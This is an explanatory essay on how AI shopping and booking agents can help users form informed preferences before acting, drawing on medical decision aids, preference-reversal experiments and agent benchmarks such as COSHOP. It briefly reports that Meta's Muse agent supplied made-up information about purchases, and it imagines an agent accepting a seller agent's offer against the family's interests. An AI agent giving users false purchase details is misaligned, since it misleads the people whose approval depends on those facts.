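# Eliciting informed preferences from users before an AI agent acts on their behalf

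## What is an informed preference, and why does an agent need one before it acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user that affect the outside world, such as buying a ticket, booking a table or sending a message. It needs to know what the user wants before it acts, but people often give instructions before they have worked out what they want, and sometimes without knowing a fact that would have changed the instruction. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem since at least the 1980s, and researchers have tested many ways of helping patients form a view before treatment begins. Agents that shop and book for millions of consumers arrived in the autumn of 2026.

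### The cheapest flight

A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a fare with an extremely long layover, and the ticket turns out to be nonrefundable. Ellis and Huang (2026) use a similar example in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to argue that delegation can go wrong even when the agent's aims don't conflict with the user's, because people cannot fully put their preferences into words.

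But that covers several different situations, which call for different remedies. Suppose the cheapest fare is $1,100 with a 19-hour wait, while $1,190 would have bought a seat with a 3-hour wait.

One traveller may have always hated long layovers but left this out of the instruction because it seemed too obvious to mention. A single question about the longest acceptable wait would have revealed this preference, and checking the traveller's earlier bookings might have too.

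Another traveller may never have thought about layovers. If asked how many hours of waiting a $90 saving is worth, this person has to work out an answer on the spot, perhaps by picturing a night on an airport bench. Asking the question alone can still be useful, but the reply will be a view the traveller has only just formed, and they may want some help in forming it.

Alternatively, the traveller may have thought about it and been content to wait, assuming the airline would allow a change of date. In that case, the traveller lacks a fact. Asking about the traveller's wishes is unlikely to reveal this, since the traveller doesn't know there is anything to mention, so the agent has to volunteer the refund terms.

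All of these people typed the same sentence and got the same ticket. An agent that sees only the request cannot tell them apart.

Better questions will not prevent every bad purchase, because an agent can miss a preference the user has already stated. Wright (2026), in *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, describes asking Muse, Meta's consumer agent, for a table for two in Midtown Manhattan within a certain budget. The agent booked a Mediterranean restaurant whose prices were well above it, which is a failure of execution. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, note that stating a goal is not enough if the agent misunderstands or ignores it, and argue that users need a way to check the agent's understanding as well as its plans. Wright also approved the booking without knowing the prices. The agent's top choice looked good to Wright,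 who told the agent to book it and opened the menu only afterwards.

### Preferences, values and what "informed" means

A preference is a ranking of options, such as one flight over another. A value is something that matters to a person across many choices, such as arriving rested or not wasting money. People form preferences from their values and their beliefs about what each option will bring, so a new fact can reverse a preference without changing the values behind it. For example, a traveller who learns that the cheap ticket is nonrefundable may switch to a more expensive one while caring just as much about money.

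An informed preference is a ranking of options that a person holds after understanding the options, their likely results and what matters to them. The ranking does not have to be prudent. If someone knows about the 19-hour wait and the refund terms, has thought about both, and still wants the $1,100 ticket, that preference is informed and the agent should buy the ticket.

The definition also can't require complete knowledge, since nobody has that about a flight, let alone an operation. In *Shared Decision Making*, Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012) offer a more practical standard, which is that people should not decide in "avoidable ignorance", a phrase they credit to the physician Al Mulley. Ignorance of the refund terms is avoidable, because the agent could have stated them in a few words, but nobody can know in advance whether the flight will leave on time. The standard doesn't settle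 which facts deserve the user's attention, and a good part of the research on decision aids addresses that question.

Preference elicitation is any process that draws out what a person wants, through questions, examples, exercises or observed choices. For the traveller who had never considered layovers, asking also helps to create the preference, so the word "elicitation" is misleading in implying that the preference already exists.

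### What medicine studied, and why

A decision aid is a tool, such as a pamphlet, video or website, for a person facing a particular choice. According to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, a decision aid at a minimum makes the decision explicit, gives evidence on the options and their benefits and harms, and helps the person clarify how much each feature matters to them. A decision aid for the Melbourne traveller would show the two fares side by side with their waiting times and refund terms, then prompt the traveller to weigh $90 against 16 hours. That prompt distinguishes it from a price-comparison page, which supplies facts but leaves the weighing to the reader.

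In shared decision making, an adviser brings the evidence, the person brings what matters to them, and the two reach a choice together. Elwyn and colleagues trace the earliest mention of it to 1982, when a US presidential commission on medical ethics took up the subject. *Choosing treatments and the role of shared decisionmaking* recounts that the commission asked practitioners to present the alternatives so that patients could choose among them, and asked patients to make their views on their own well-being clear. Elwyn and colleagues describe the process as a movement from initial preferences to informed ones. On their account, a doctor who opens with "what would you like?" asks too soon, because patients need to know what the options involve before they can judge what is important to them.

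Medicine took an interest because, for many medical choices, the best option depends on what the patient cares about. Every option, including watching and waiting, has its own risks, benefits and side effects. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, a 2012 article in the medical journal BMJ, argues that an accurate medical diagnosis is therefore no longer enough to choose a treatment. The doctor also needs an accurate "preference diagnosis", which the article says doctors often get wrong. One example is screening in pregnancy for an abnormal number of chromosomes. *The Meaning of Screening*, a paper about an educational game on such screening, describes patients weighing unfamiliar trade-offs between risk, uncertainty and their own values, with no "correct" medical option to fall back on. Two patients who have the same results and understand them equally well can reasonably choose differently.

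Many of the tasks people delegate to agents, such as choosing flights, hotels, insurance and presents, resemble the medical case in that the best choice depends on the user. Some tasks leave the agent little to find out. If a user wants a particular book and two reliable shops sell it on the same terms, the cheaper shop is better for nearly everybody.

### Agents that already spend money

Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. It can browse the web, send email and book travel, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Constantin (2026), *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. They used it most often for shopping and spent an average of over $200 per purchase, according to figures from Meta's chief executive in Osmonbekov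 (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, also appeared in September. They came only with a $100 plan until December 2, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can send email and make purchases, among other things, depending on which accounts and services the user connects. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

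Both companies keep the user involved for now. Muse has a separate control system that allows low-risk tasks but stops to ask the user before anything consequential. Dots pay through a digital wallet, and OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). The wallet launched on November 13 for subscribers on the more expensive plan. Less than three weeks later, it became available on the $20 plan in the United States (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

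A fingerprint shows who approved a purchase, but not whether that person understood what they were buying. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand over purchases entirely, approving them in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods. The traveller's $1,100 ticket would meet all of those conditions.

### What changes when the adviser also acts

People can question bad advice before they act on it. A patient who hears a poor recommendation can look things up, talk to relatives and come back with doubts. Elwyn and colleagues treat time for this as a central part of the process. Even when the surgeon who recommends an operation also performs it, there is usually a gap between the conversation and the operation. An agent can shorten that gap to a second or two. When it acts without asking, its reading of the user's wishes takes effect before anyone has checked it. An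 approval request, a message in which the agent asks the user to allow a specific action, gives the user a chance to check. But the user often depends on the agent for the facts as well, and those can be wrong. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), internal posts at Meta describe Muse supplying made-up information about purchases.

Some actions are also impossible, difficult, or expensive to undo. A guest can usually cancel a restaurant reservation, so a wrong guess about dinner does little harm. A wrong guess can do more harm when the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket or emails an employer. An agent therefore does not need an equally well-informed preference for everything it does. It has more reason to gather information before acting when the action is harder or more expensive to undo, and when the user is more likely to want it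 undone.

The number of decisions, however, limits how much an agent can ask. A decision aid is built around one choice, and a patient may happily give an hour to a choice about cancer treatment. A family holiday involves dozens of small choices about dates, bags, rooms and transfers, and no one will sit through an exercise for each. Wright estimated that booking just the flight would have taken perhaps twenty minutes on a travel website. With Muse it became a long, disorganised conversation, with repeated scrolling back to recall the options. If every step needs the user's attention, there is little reason to have an agent.

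Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that an agent which needs approval for each purchase is only a faster checkout button. Wagman expects users to move from approving single payments to approving general instructions, and thinks they should. To show what can go wrong, Wagman imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," Wagman writes. Wagman proposes an instruction that records the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept, and when the agent must check with them, for example before buying anything nonrefundable.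 This seems right as far as it goes, but the traveller who had never thought about layovers could not have written that instruction, because it requires users to know their priorities already and to foresee which terms will matter.

The provider also has its own interests. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Osmonbekov observes that shopping through the agent gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that business models change and that users have no way to see the resulting conflict. Doctors can also have a financial stake in a treatment, but medicine has worked on rules for such conflicts. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) summarises standards for decision aids whose core subjects include balanced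 information and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

Sellers also affect which options an agent can find. Amazon moved to block Muse from its shop almost immediately, and in November United Airlines announced limits on agents' access to its site, both directly and through travel agencies. An agent asked for the cheapest flight may therefore find only the cheapest among airlines that allow it access. A user who does not know this lacks a fact that could easily change the request.

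### What trials with patients can show about agents

Most of the evidence on helping people reach informed preferences comes from health care. The 2024 Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covers 209 trials with over 107,000 participants. The trials concerned 71 different decisions, most commonly treatment for heart and circulatory disease and screening or treatment for cancer. These are serious, mostly one-off choices. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions* defines to include general information, a guideline summary or nothing at all. Reporting was often too thin to assess the trials fully, and for 161 of them the reviewers could not establish whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid.

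So an effect found in these trials should not be taken as a forecast for someone choosing a hotel. Findings about people in general ought to carry over better, such as how they read a percentage or whether they know their own priorities before anyone asks. Patients and travellers read a table of numbers in much the same way. Findings that depend on patience probably carry over least, because people will put up with more questions when deciding about surgery than when buying a plane ticket.

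Experiments with agents come closer in form, but they also have gaps. Ellis and Huang analysed 267 adults in the United States who chose between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI model to choose for them, with real money at stake. The experiment tests how well people can put their preferences into words. But participants could see each lottery's prizes, odds and summary statistics, so nobody was in the position of the traveller who did not know that the ticket was nonrefundable.

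## Do users already have preferences, or do they form them when asked?

For many choices, people may not already have preferences. Measuring how well people can put their preferences into words, as Ellis and Huang did, presupposes that they do. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question or looking at options. The traveller who had never thought about layovers would have to form one this way.

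*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) argues that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only so much information, and that they form preferences using whatever strategy suits the task. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) similarly argues that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values.

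### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), which gave people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

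In the main experiment, 173 male undergraduates said which bet in each pair they would rather play, the safe one or the long shot. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for that ticket. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot and then putting a higher price on the safe bet was rare, and 144 students never did it. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high when they reversed.

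Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that pricing a bet and choosing between two bets direct attention to different things. A person naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but a person choosing has no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets fits this account. More people chose the safe bet when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, though prices stayed the same. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people priced the long shot higher, with no effect on which bet they chose.

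Because the students in the main experiment knew that the bets were imaginary, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another version in which 14 students played for real money. These students got long individual instructions and several chances to reconsider. They picked the safe bet in 57% of cases, and in just over half of those they still priced the long shot higher, compared with 83% in the imaginary version. Money and care may therefore reduce the effect, but 14 people is too few to say by how much. Lichtenstein and Slovic also recorded an interview afterwards with a student who had chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 three times in a row. He had priced the near-certain bet at 400 each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices.

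An agent booking flights could run into the same thing, although nobody ran this experiment with plane tickets. If the agent asks "how much extra would you pay for a shorter wait?", the traveller might think mainly about money and say $50. If it shows the two fares side by side, the same person might think about the 19 hours and pick the seat that costs $90 more.

Theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking of options. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures produce different rankings. More practically, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring a preference is closer to architecture than to archaeology, because the person asking helps to build the preference.

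### What people already know

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the goods were unfamiliar. Few undergraduates had ever priced a lottery ticket, and Lichtenstein and Slovic chose bets of nearly equal value, so a small influence could easily change how people ranked them. Someone who flies every month has slept on the bench and knows what avoiding it is worth to them. A vegetarian knows before the waiter arrives that they don't want steak. People who buy a good repeatedly have learned what they like by living with their earlier choices, so when asked, they can simply recall their preference.

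This seems right, and it is consistent with the constructive view, since Bettman and colleagues claim only that consumers *often* lack well-defined preferences. The gambling experiments didn't use familiar things, so we can't tell from them how far the effect extends to such things. A single purchase usually involves both settled and unformed preferences, which is a problem for an agent. A frequent flyer may have a firm view about aisle seats but none about whether a fare should allow name changes.

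### A shopper who learns while shopping

Many tests of AI agents assume that users already have all their preferences. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited test based on travel planning, uses a language model to play a user who has every preference from the start but mentions none of them in the opening request. When the agent asks about a relevant topic, the simulated user hints at the answer. For example, it says "I always keep my schedule packed tight" to hint that it wants direct flights. In the main setting, even the best model drew out only 26% of the preferences by asking, which shows that these 2025 models asked poorly. But because the simulated user always has an answer ready, the benchmark rewards an agent for asking more questions and never for explaining anything.

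Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, object to this. Their example is a beginner buying hiking boots, who can give a size and a budget but has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), which affects what ground the boots are safe on. Asking this person for a preferred lug depth is useless. They instead propose a model of the user called COPREF, short for co-constructed preferences.

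COPREF begins with the set of all the features that might matter, such as price, width and lug depth. The user has one target item, and the preferred value of each feature is whatever value the target has. If the target costs under $50, the user wants to pay under $50. At the outset, however, the user is aware of only a few of these preferences. Saracay and colleagues call the features on which the user has formed a preference by turn *t* the preference state, *S*ₜ. After each message from the agent, the state grows:

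*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ {features that the message raised in a way that suits them}

Features are never removed from the set. At the end, the user judges the agent's recommendations using only the features in the final state, so a shopper who never learned about width cannot tell a well-fitting boot from a narrow one, even if the agent recommends both.

What suits a feature depends on what the person needs in order to form a view. Saracay and colleagues take their categories from economists' work of the 1970s on how consumers judge products:

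- **Search features** are ones the person can already answer, such as size or price. A question is enough.
- **Experience features** are ones the person recognises on sight but could not have described, such as the look of a neckline. The agent has to show examples.
- **Credence features** require some knowledge first, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell. The agent has to explain.

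Questions can elicit preferences only about search features, though examples and explanations can also be used for these. The same feature can fall into different categories for different people. For example, a tailor doesn't need lyocell explained. *Experience* features have a close parallel in writing. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a tool for adjusting a draft's style, notes that a writer may not think to ask for a less deferential message but may realise they want one once the tool offers that control.

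### Twenty-five people and a sweater

Saracay and colleagues checked the model with a small study. Twenty-five people, mostly under 30 and recruited by word of mouth, imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style, they could answer a question directly, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help got it and then had another chance to answer.

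Every participant asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everybody. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

The study provides good evidence that people know only some of what they want, and that they can often tell which kind of help they need. The two percentages are weaker evidence, because Saracay and colleagues counted any typed answer as a formed preference and had no comparison group that was simply asked the question again. Some people might have typed something the second time anyway. No one bought a sweater either, so the study cannot show whether people would have kept to their answers when shopping.

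### From 94% to 28%

The same paper introduces COSHOP, a benchmark in which agents recommend clothes, films and books to simulated COPREF users. Each catalogue has 100 users, each based on a real person's record, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue and writes a report recommending five items. A language model playing the user picks one, using only the user's final preference state. The agent and user succeed if the pick is the target.

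Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time on average when it was given the full list of preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2's scores help separate the two parts of this drop. It scored 57.0% with users who could answer any question, and 27.7% when users needed examples or explanations of some features.

The share of targets that each pair found after conversation varied a good deal by catalogue, according to Saracay and colleagues:

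| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

No model scored above 56% on any catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, did best on average. It usually used all five turns and left its users with the most complete preferences, though it was not especially good at searching. GPT-5.2 ended more than a third of its conversations after two turns and started searching. It used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said clearly. For example, it asked a user who wanted a film with a strong adult female lead how strict that requirement was.

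None of the models opened any credence features, because none volunteered explanations. They did show examples, but tended to describe only the features the user had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced those descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, the share of preferences that users formed with GPT-4.1 mini rose from 44% to 61%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

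That gain is encouraging, but a simulated user reads differently from a person. A COPREF user who sees a description listing dozens of attributes forms a preference on every experience feature in it at once, while a human shopper would skim. So the result shows that agents were leaving out facts that could have helped, but not how many of those facts a person would take in.

The benchmark's sorting of features is also rougher than the theory behind it. In the sweater study, people showed what they needed by asking for it. In COSHOP, Saracay and colleagues infer the categories from purchase records. A feature value that someone picks unusually often counts as search, and one that is rare or that they tend to avoid counts as credence. The benchmark therefore treats a book's author as a credence feature for all 100 readers, which implies that each of them needs a technical explanation before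 having a view on who wrote it. It also treats whether a coat is waterproof as something every shopper has to see in an example. The transcripts clearly show that agents rarely explain things, but the size of the penalty for this depends partly on how the benchmark sorts features.

### Newer tests, and not quite newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have released considerably stronger models since the COSHOP paper appeared in June 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now. Two papers from later that summer report broadly similar results, but neither tests the newer models.

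*AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel, includes "triggered preferences", which the simulated user reveals only after the agent mentions the relevant fact. A runner might want carbon-fibre plates in a shoe only after hearing that they exist. In shopping, agents met 71% to 84% of the firm preferences that users had left unsaid, but only 9% to 30% of the triggered ones. The second range is based on about 35 preferences in the test set, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. The gap was smaller in travel, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 met about 88% of the unsaid preferences and 65% of the triggered ones. Telling the models to reason about their uncertainty before each step did not reliably help. The models *AcCoRD* tested, including GPT-5.1, were older than the best that COSHOP tested.

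Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, compared language models with people in the assistant's role. (A POMDP is a mathematical description of acting on incomplete information.) Fifty people each questioned a simulated shopper and then guessed which of 15 similar products it wanted. They were right 48% of the time, against 36.9% for the best model. With only five products and wide margins of error, that difference is not decisive. The stronger evidence is that the typical model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5% when it read the conversations that people had held. The models could infer what the shopper wanted from a good conversation, but they were bad at holding one. Dai and colleagues ran them with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, which may have made their questioning worse.

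### The sweater in the user's head

Under COPREF's formula, users discover their preferences rather than construct them, although the paper's title refers to construction. The user's preferred lug depth is the target boot's lug depth, which is set before the conversation starts. The agent can affect whether the user becomes aware of that preference, but not what it is.

This difference rules out the problem that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. A COPREF user may leave different things unsaid depending on how they are asked, but will never give opposite answers about the same feature. An agent also cannot talk the user into a new preference. In the formula, more conversation can only bring the user closer to the truth. With a real person, it might also change what they value, a risk related to steering.

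Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable than their model allows. A hidden target is practical because without one there is no right answer to score against. But a past purchase is a doubtful substitute for a right answer. Someone might not have bought their last sweater if anyone had explained the fabric to them. An agent that explained it and led the user to a better sweater would fail the test.

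The other studies share this assumption. UserBench and Dai and colleagues both give the simulated user a fixed goal, and *AcCoRD*'s triggered preferences are written into the simulator's instructions from the beginning, to be revealed at the right moment. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to help users work out what they want from a piece of writing or a drawing, and say explicitly that they "model discovery rather than construction". Their agent can bring up only possibilities that the user already leans towards.

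In a study of 75 people writing stories, poems and essays with an AI model, only four conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference. This suggests people mostly narrow down what they want as they go, but it may also mean they settle into whatever direction an early draft takes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody tested whether the same writer would want something different after seeing a different first draft.

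So these benchmarks can show that an agent failed to mention something the user would have wanted to know, but not whether the preference that came out of the conversation was a good one to act on.

### What makes one preference better than another?

If a student would rather play the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, an agent that heard either answer alone could truthfully claim to be following his wishes. To say that one answer deserves more weight, we need some standard beyond the fact that he gave it.

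Full-information accounts in philosophy tie a person's good to what they would want if they knew enough. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt holds that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual position. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who understood this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) sets a more modest condition, that the desire come from an appreciation of what its object is really like.

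These accounts explain well why the nonrefundable ticket was a mistake. The user would have stopped wanting it after reading one sentence about the refund terms.

The critics focus on larger choices. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could ever compare whole lives. Not knowing the alternatives is part of some lives, such as that of an Amish person unaware of what else society offers. Nobody can know from the inside what that is like while also knowing all the other options. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why the fully informed self's verdict should count for the actual person. Taking in that much information could change someone's character, and the informed self might no longer care about the same things.

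Sobel's objection has little force for a flight, because comparing a 3-hour wait with a 19-hour one does not require anyone to live two lives. It has more force if a user asks an agent to help choose a city to move to. Rosati's worry applies more widely, because an agent could justify its choice by saying "you would want this if you knew what I know", which the user has no way to check.

The gambling experiments raise a different difficulty, and to my mind a more serious one for everyday purchases.

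The students knew the odds and the prizes in both tasks, but they still ranked the bets one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. Although more information would have helped Lonnie, it would not have settled which bet these students preferred. The question "What would this person want if fully informed?" may therefore have more than one answer, depending on how someone asks it.

That is a reason to look at how a preference came about as well as at what the person knew. Payne and colleagues call for a "building code" for preferences, a set of guidelines that reduce faults in how people construct them. Someone could apply the code without knowing what the ideal preference would be, just as an inspector can check a house without knowing what the ideal house would look like. Elwyn and colleagues' rule against avoidable ignorance would fit in such a code, since it concerns what the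 adviser did and doesn't require guessing what the person would want if they knew everything.

The reversals also suggest that an agent should ask about an important choice in more than one way, though a $12 lunch isn't worth the trouble. The agent could ask the traveller what a shorter wait is worth, then show the two fares and ask which one to buy. If the answers agree, the agent has some reason to rely on them. If they conflict, it can point that out: "You told me you'd pay $50 extra, but you've picked the fare that costs $90 more. Which matters more here?" The conflict doesn't show which answer is correct, but the traveller can resolve it before the agent spends the money.

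Payne and colleagues add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. A company predicting what a hurried shopper will buy has reason to reproduce the hurry, while an agent meant to buy what suits the shopper has reason to remove it. Tests of agents could make the same distinction. The sweater study counted a preference as formed once the participant had typed an answer. A stricter study would ask the question again a week later, in a different form, and count only the answers that had not changed.

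## Do decision aids lead people to choices that fit what they want?

A stable preference can still lead someone to an option that doesn't suit them, so getting the same answer a week later doesn't show that a choice fits what the person wants. Researchers who test decision aids have tried to check this more directly by recording what matters to each person and comparing it with what the person chose. They call the degree of fit values congruence.

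### A decision aid about statins

In *Are statins the best choice for me?*, NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England's health service, recommends that doctors offer statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) to people with at least a 10% chance of developing cardiovascular disease in the next ten years. NICE stresses the word "offer". People at this level of risk should think about whether to take a statin and make the decision themselves.

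NICE also publishes a decision aid for this choice, *Should I take a statin?*, for people who do not have heart disease and have not had a stroke. Patients can use it to discuss the options with a doctor, pharmacist or nurse. It explains what heart disease and stroke are and how likely the reader is to get them. It also covers what taking a statin involves, how much it lowers the risk, its possible side effects, and what else the reader can do to lower the risk. To explain a 10% risk, NICE asks people to picture 100 possible futures, in 10 of which they develop the disease.

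NICE wrote its aid for one decision, but Stacey, O'Connor and Jacobsen's *Ottawa Personal Decision Guide for Two* (2015) is a blank form for any decision. People write down the reasons to choose or avoid each option and rate how much each reason matters to them, from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("a great deal"). They also note who else is involved, which option that person prefers, and whether that person is pressuring them. The Melbourne traveller might give "saves $90" a 2 and "19 hours in an airport" a 4. The form doesn't supply missing facts, though, so a traveller who doesn't know that the ticket is nonrefundable wouldn't list that as a reason to avoid it.

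### Who checks the aid?

A decision aid can also mislead. Stacey and Volk recount that when researchers founded the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration in 2003, one concern was that people could use aids to present biased information. More than 100 researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers from 14 countries helped draw up the first criteria, which became a checklist of 74 items. IPDAS later proposed a shorter set, with six criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid and six more for certification, plus four for aids about screening.

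*Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring in the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* gives slightly different basic criteria. Besides setting out the options and helping people weigh them, a decision aid must describe the health condition and identify its audience. Washington State began certifying aids against the IPDAS criteria in 2016 and gives stronger legal protection to clinicians who use a certified aid.

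Only some aids pass such checks. NHS Scotland's *Lipid lowering to prevent cardiovascular disease* reports that an aid on lowering cholesterol gives its evidence, its updating policy and the uncertainty in its figures. But *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* (2026) reviewed nine aids about clot-dissolving drugs and found that six failed at least one of the six basic criteria.

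### Feeling informed and being informed

Trials of decision aids measure several things. The simplest is knowledge, which researchers test with factual questions and usually score out of 100. They also ask people how likely various outcomes are and count how many answer accurately.

The Decisional Conflict Scale, by contrast, measures how people feel about a decision. The standard version has 16 statements, such as "I know the benefits of each option" and "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me". People answer each on a five-point scale from strongly agree (0) to strongly disagree (4), and the score is

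score = 25 × (sum of the answers ÷ 16)

so it runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100. Groups of three or four statements also give separate scores for feeling informed, being clear about one's values, feeling supported, feeling certain, and having made a good decision. Someone who agrees with everything, but never strongly, scores exactly 25. O'Connor (1993), in *User Manual*, associates scores below 25 with going ahead with a decision, and scores above 37.5 with putting it off or feeling unsure about carrying it out.

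A traveller who has never thought about refunds might strongly agree that they know the risks of each fare, and so get the best possible score for feeling informed because they don't know what they are missing. Conversely, learning about a real drawback can make a choice harder. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that an exercise improved values congruence without reducing decisional conflict or making people feel clearer about their values.

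The timing of the measurement also matters, because people may feel torn halfway through a decision and settled once they have made it. Most of the studies in *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* did not report when they measured decisional conflict.

### When does a choice count as informed?

The best-known way to combine knowledge and congruence is the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which Marteau and colleagues published in 2001. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, describe how it works for a screening test. People answer eight multiple-choice questions about the test and rate their attitude to it on four seven-point scales. Researchers then record whether they take it. Each result becomes one of two values, and a choice is informed only if the person has good knowledge and acts in line with their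 attitude:

| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Takes the test | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| Good | Negative | No | Yes |
| Good | Positive | No | No |
| Good | Negative | Yes | No |
| Poor | Either | Either | No |

An advantage of this measure is that turning down the test can count as an informed choice, as taking it can, so a clinic can't improve its results just by persuading more people to be screened.

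The cut-offs are more questionable. Sprosen and colleagues give them as above 4 for good knowledge and above 22 for a positive attitude. If the attitude scales run from 1 to 7, a woman who gives a mildly favourable 5 on all four scores only 20. Her attitude would count as negative, and if she took the test, her choice would count as uninformed. Critics also object that researchers disagree about what counts as good knowledge, and that the measure does not assess whether the person deliberated.

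The measure also depends heavily on which facts researchers test. The traveller had a positive attitude to the cheapest ticket and bought it, so the choice was congruent. Researchers would find the problem only if they thought to ask about refunds. Patients differ on what they want to know. In one surgical trial that Sprosen and colleagues cite, 88% wanted to hear how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details.

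Sprosen and colleagues compared 16 systematic reviews and found no agreed way to define or measure informed choice. Researchers also tend to measure knowledge, which is easier to assess than whether people's choices match their values. In one of those reviews, 36 of 49 decision aid trials measured knowledge, but only 12 measured whether choices matched values.

### What 209 trials found

The 2024 Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, pooled trials that compared decision aids with usual care. Its main results were:

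| Outcome | Difference with a decision aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice fits informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | 9,377 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 | 107 | 25,492 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | 7,796 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.02 points lower | 7.74 to 12.31 lower | 58 | 12,104 |
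| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 7.86 points lower | 6.02 to 9.69 lower | 55 | 11,880 |
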